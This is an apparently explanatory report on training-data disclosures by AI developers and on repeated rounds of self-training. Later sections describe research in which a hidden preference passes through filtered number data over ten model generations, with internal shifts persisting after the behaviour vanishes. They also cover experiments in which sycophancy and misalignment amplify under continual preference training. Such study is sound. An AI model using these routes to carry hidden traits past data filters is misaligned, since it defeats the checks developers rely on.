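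Google's training summary for Gemma 4 follows the official form but gives readers little information. The AI Accountability Lab's *Gemma 4* (2026) scores it 59.54% for transparency and 53.6% for usefulness. That page converts both scores to a C, while the Lab's overall list has a C+ for transparency. The main weakness was general wording where the form requires details. Google was asked to list large public datasets but answered that its data came from sectors such as education, government and research, so the section on public data scored 6.92% for transparency and zero for usefulness. The section on synthetic and other data, where Google named the Gemini 3 family, scored 78.18% and 58.62%.

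The Lab also found the summary almost identical to the one for the Gemini 3 Pro family. That similarity doesn't establish which model, if any, Google names as the generator of Gemini 3 Pro's synthetic data. It would make little sense for Google to list the Gemini 3 family as the only source of the synthetic data it was trained on, unless earlier versions in the family generated training data for later ones.

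The AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) gives OpenAI's training summary 67.59% for transparency and 47.52% for usefulness overall, but gives its synthetic-data section 92.73% and 70.73%. The Lab noted that the list of models that generated the data might be incomplete and that "GPT-5.4" might refer to more than one model. It graded the version dated 26 June 2026. OpenAI updated the summary on 29 July but still labels it version 1, so readers can't easily tell whether the list changed.

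The scores measure how well a company filled in the form, and the Lab has no way to check a training run. A summary can lose accuracy points for a vague or incorrectly formatted date. The grades also don't reflect how much a developer has disclosed elsewhere. DeepSeek described R1's starting weights and teachers in unusual detail, yet DeepSeek-V4's summary received a D+ on both measures.

The AI Accountability Lab's pages also label each model as either new or fine-tuned. The *Claude Opus 4.1* and *Claude Opus 4.5* pages have the label "New model" although the Lab found no summary for either model, so the label is not good evidence that Anthropic trained them from scratch.

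Enforcement could improve the summaries. The summaries for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 4 are dated 29, 30 and 31 July 2026, just before the AI Office gained the power to impose fines. The Lab, citing the news outlet Euractiv, says the AI Office is now investigating whether companies comply. But even a company that completed the form perfectly would not have to identify a private base model or an unreleased teacher.

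### What each company has stated

In the table below, a company counts as having stated the starting weights only if it identifies the checkpoint or says that training began from random weights. It counts as having stated the generator if it names at least one model that supplied synthetic data.

| Company and models | Starting weights stated? | Generator stated? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: Gemini 3 Pro | No, only "not a modification or a fine-tune" | Not in the model card; EU summary not established | Neither in the card |
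| Google: Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.1 Flash-Lite | No, only "based on Gemini 3 Pro" | Not in the model cards | Neither in the cards |
| Google: Gemini 4 Argon | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Google: Gemma 4 | No, only "not a modification or a fine-tune" | Yes, the Gemini 3 family | Generator only |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | No, only "not a modification or a fine-tune" | Yes, earlier GPT models | Generator only |
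| Anthropic: Claude Opus 5 | No, only "Not applicable" | Not established | Starting weights not stated; generator not established |

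## Repeated rounds of self-training: restart from the base model or continue from the last one

OpenAI confirms in its summaries that its new models train on data from their immediate predecessors, so a trait could pass through several generations in a row. Whether it would fade or grow may depend on whether each new model restarts from the base model, making it a same-base successor of the last, or continues from the last model's weights, making it a finished-model successor. Developers face the same choice within a single model's post-training, when one round's model generates data for the next.

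### Where each round starts

In *STaR* (short for Self-Taught Reasoner), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) restarted training from the original pretrained model in each round. They had GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, write out its reasoning for thousands of problems, and they kept the reasoning that led to correct answers. For problems the model got wrong, they gave it the answer as a hint and asked it to try again. They then fine-tuned the original model on the results, and the fine-tuned model wrote the next round's reasoning. They restarted each time to avoid overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples at the expense of general skill.

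In *Beyond Human Data* (2023), Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues restart from the base model for much the same reason. They tested their method, ReST-EM, on Google's PaLM 2 models and compared it with ReST, an earlier method that continues from the last round's model. The two methods did about equally well on the kind of programming problem used in training, but the restarted model did much better on a separate set of problems, HumanEval.

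In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues instead started each round from the previous round's model. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on human-written examples, then had it write and score four answers to each new prompt. The best and worst answers to each prompt formed a pair for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. The resulting model then wrote and scored answers for another round of DPO on its own weights. Each model was meant to be better than the last at both answering and judging answers.

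Meta probably restarted from the base model in each round of Llama 3's post-training, but its description is ambiguous. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The latest chat model, usually the best from the previous round, generated 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and a reward model selected the best. Meta then fine-tuned "the pre-trained language model" on these answers and other data, which suggests it restarted each time. However, the section on code describes each round as "building on the previous one", which could refer to the weights or only to the data. Meta's description of the rounds doesn't give a reason for restarting or continuing.

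Llama 3 was also trained on the output of a more distantly related model. Meta branched a code expert off the main pretraining run, trained it on another 1 trillion tokens of mostly code, and used it to write answers to coding prompts. The expert and Llama 3 shared an earlier checkpoint but had been trained separately since then.

| Procedure | Starting weights of later rounds | What the previous round's model supplied |
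|---|---|---|
| STaR (2022) | Original pretrained model | Reasoning that led to correct answers |
| ReST-EM (2023) | Base model | Correct solutions |
| Self-Rewarding Language Models (2024) | Previous round's model | Answers and scores |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Probably the pretrained checkpoint | Answers chosen by a reward model |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | V3-Base | Correct solutions |
| Process-based Self-Rewarding (2025) | Previous round's model | Preferences between reasoning steps |

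Both approaches remain in use. *AdaSTaR* (2025) divides methods like STaR into "resetting" and "accumulating", and three of its four accumulating examples are from 2025. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also accumulates, training each model from the previous one on preferences that the previous model generated. Kimi K2.5, released in 2026, trained on its own successful attempts between rounds of reinforcement learning, but the starting weights for that step are not established.

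### Ability, diversity and visible habits

Repeated rounds usually improved the models at first. GPT-J reached 89.5% on addition problems after 16 rounds of STaR, compared with 76.3% for a version trained without written reasoning. On competition mathematics problems, a PaLM 2 model scored 41% after two rounds of ReST-EM and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many solutions gave 40.3%, so the improvement did not come only from more data. But on programming problems, the second round made the model worse. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, because they had only about a third as many programming problems as mathematics problems.

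Methods that continue from the last model show a similar limit. The Self-Rewarding models' win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4% over three rounds. But *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) reports that two related methods did worse in their third round than in their second, possibly because they reused the same prompts.

Singh and colleagues also checked whether ReST-EM had made the model's answers less varied. They sampled many solutions to each problem and counted it as solved if any was correct. A model that keeps producing the same solution gains little from extra attempts. The fine-tuned model beat the base model for every number of attempts, so its answers were still varied enough to be useful. However, its lead was usually largest with one attempt.

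Some habits did grow or spread. The Self-Rewarding models' average answer length rose from 1,092 to 1,552 and then 2,552. Yuan and colleagues note that judges tend to rate longer answers higher. Each model judged its own answers, so a slight preference for length could have reinforced itself. In Llama 3's early rounds, Meta found too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies in the training data, and removed or rebalanced those examples. All of these habits are visible in the text, so they aren't evidence of hidden transfer.

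### Model collapse

When models train on earlier models' text for many generations, their text can drift from the original human writing and become less varied. Researchers call this model collapse. It can happen when each generation restarts from the same base model, because whatever one generation's text leaves out is also missing from the next generation's training data. In one condition of *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), a study of bias, the latest model writes a new set of biographies and a fresh copy of the base model trains on them.

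Keeping human-written data in the training mix helps, because the next model can still learn a rare expression that the previous one failed to produce. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, cite earlier experiments in which mixing real data with synthetic data prevented collapse. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* cites research suggesting that collapse depends on how much human data the developer keeps and how the models generate the rest.

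A loss of quality or diversity is not evidence of hidden trait transfer. Collapse can happen without a teacher that has an unusual trait, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that subliminal learning need not make a model worse. Even a specific bias that grows over generations could have another source. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) treats self-training as a chain of learners, each of which adds its own built-in biases to what it learned from the last. For instance, if every copy of a base model has a slight bias toward short sentences, sentences may get shorter each generation without any hidden signal from the first teacher. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a control chain that starts from a teacher without the trait.

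### A hidden preference over ten generations

The August 2026 review of model collapse noted that research on subliminal learning had covered only one round of training, and suggested testing whether traits persist over several. In September, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen et al., 2026) reported a test over ten generations.

Vo and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples of answers that named the owl. This teacher continued 30,000 lists of random numbers, and a filter kept only continuations made of digits, spaces and punctuation. A fresh copy of the original Qwen model trained on the remaining continuations and then wrote numbers for the next generation. Every student therefore started from the same weights, and only the first teacher trained on text about owls. The researchers built three such chains and asked each model 20 questions about choosing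 an animal, three times each.

They also measured how far each model's internal activations had shifted in the direction associated with the owl preference. For each chain, they took this direction from the teachers of the other two chains, so they never compared a model with its own teacher's direction. The table combines the three chains.

| Generation | Answers naming the owl, usual system prompt | Answers naming the owl, empty system prompt | Internal shift, relative to the teacher's |
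|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| 1 | 55.6% | 1.1% | 75% |
| 10 | 21.1% | 0% | 58% |

The original Qwen model never named the owl in 300 answers, so the preference survived ten rounds of training on only numbers. Most of the drop in owl answers came in the first round, and the decline then slowed. On average, each generation kept 86% of the previous one's rate of owl answers between generations 1 and 5, and 93% between generations 5 and 10. Ten generations are too few to tell whether the rate would reach zero or level off above it.

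The tenth-generation students never named the owl when the system prompt was empty, but their internal shift remained. To test whether it could still affect behaviour, Vo and colleagues made a steering vector from each of these students and added it to the original model. At the highest steering strength in their main results, the steered model named the owl in 21.1% of answers with the usual prompt and 18.9% with the empty one.

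A control chain that started from a teacher without the owl preference showed almost no shift, and steering with its vector produced no owl answers, though the chain ran for only two generations. A fourth chain started from a teacher that had the owl preference but mostly answered the number task with words. Few of that teacher's answers passed the filter, and its students' answers did not show the preference.

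The results probably overstate what would happen with a randomly chosen teacher, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three main teachers for the high share of their number answers that passed the filter. That share ranged from 1.5% to 96.5% across eight teachers that differed only in their random seed, although all eight named the owl every time. The experiments also used LoRA, and each student trained only on its predecessor's numbers. First-generation students named the owl in 1.7% of answers with a higher LoRA rank, and in 0% with a version that trained more parts of the network. But the teachers in those tests also left much less data after filtering, so the cause is unclear.

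### An illustration of weights and data together

Each student in Vo and colleagues' chains starts from clean weights, so traits can pass from one model to the next only through the training data. When a developer continues from the last model, traits also carry over in the weights. The following example uses invented numbers to show how these two routes could combine.

Suppose that a successor's weights retain a share $w$ of its predecessor's trait after other training, and that the predecessor's data closes a share $r$ of the remaining gap. If $T_n$ is the strength of the trait in generation $n$, then

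$$T_{n+1} = \big[w + r(1-w)\big]\,T_n.$$

With $w = 0.7$ and $r = 0.4$, each generation keeps $0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.82$ of the trait.

| Starting weights and data | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue, with the predecessor's data ($w = 0.7$, $r = 0.4$) | 82% | 67% | 55% |
| Continue, without it ($w = 0.7$, $r = 0$) | 70% | 49% | 34% |
| Restart from a clean base, with the data ($w = 0$, $r = 0.4$) | 40% | 16% | 6% |

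In this example, restarting removes most of the trait within three generations even though the data still transmits it. But the example assumes that both shares stay constant, an assumption that did not hold in Vo and colleagues' experiment. They restarted each generation, so $w$ was zero, and the first student kept 55.6% of the teacher's owl answers. If every later student had kept 55.6% of its predecessor's rate, only about 0.3% would have remained by generation ten, instead of 21.1%. The preference may have been harder to pass on in the first step because the first teacher learned it from text about owls, whereas every later teacher learned it from numbers.

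Under this formula, the trait also cannot grow from one generation to the next as long as $w$ and $r$ are between 0 and 1. In practice, it could still grow if a reward or judge favoured it, if the developer kept the answers that showed it most strongly, or if the base model already tended to show it.

### When traits grow

Roe and colleagues tested when traits visible in the text grow stronger. They trained models to have one of seven such traits, including sycophancy, misalignment, superstitious optimism and a mystical, emotional tone. Each model then wrote training data for the next, and GPT-4o mini scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, its score was at least 15 points above the first trained model's.

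When each cycle restarted from the initial model and trained it to imitate the previous model's text, traits mostly faded or stayed level. With enough data, the mystical tone lasted at least 20 cycles without growing. In 270 runs in which the models wrote documents instead of chat answers, traits grew in only 12. Small changes could also prevent growth. Superstitious optimism grew in one experiment that began with 24 examples, but with 26 it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. Where traits did grow, the text usually deteriorated, in one case into little more than repeated lucky emojis.

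Continuing from the last model with DPO amplified traits much more reliably. In each cycle, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model. Imitation doesn't push a student past its teacher's level of a trait, but DPO widens the difference between preferred and rejected answers, so it can push a trait past the level in the preferred ones. The next cycle starts from that stronger trait. DPO normally penalizes moving too far from a reference model, but here the reference was each cycle's starting model, so the penalty did not limit the total change over many cycles.

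In some runs the trait became extreme. The answers often remained coherent, though their sentences became shorter, so a developer who checked only quality scores might not notice a problem. When Roe and colleagues restarted each cycle from the initial model but still used DPO, the traits mostly stopped growing. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and its growth ended after the second cycle.

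In this setup, users always prefer the newest model's answers, which exaggerates the pressure a real developer would face. The Self-Rewarding models' answers also grew longer, which fits the same pattern, but there was no restarted version for comparison, so we can't tell whether continuing from the last weights was the cause. It is also unknown whether a hidden trait would grow under these conditions. Vo and colleagues propose testing this by running their number chains with continual preference training and no restarts.
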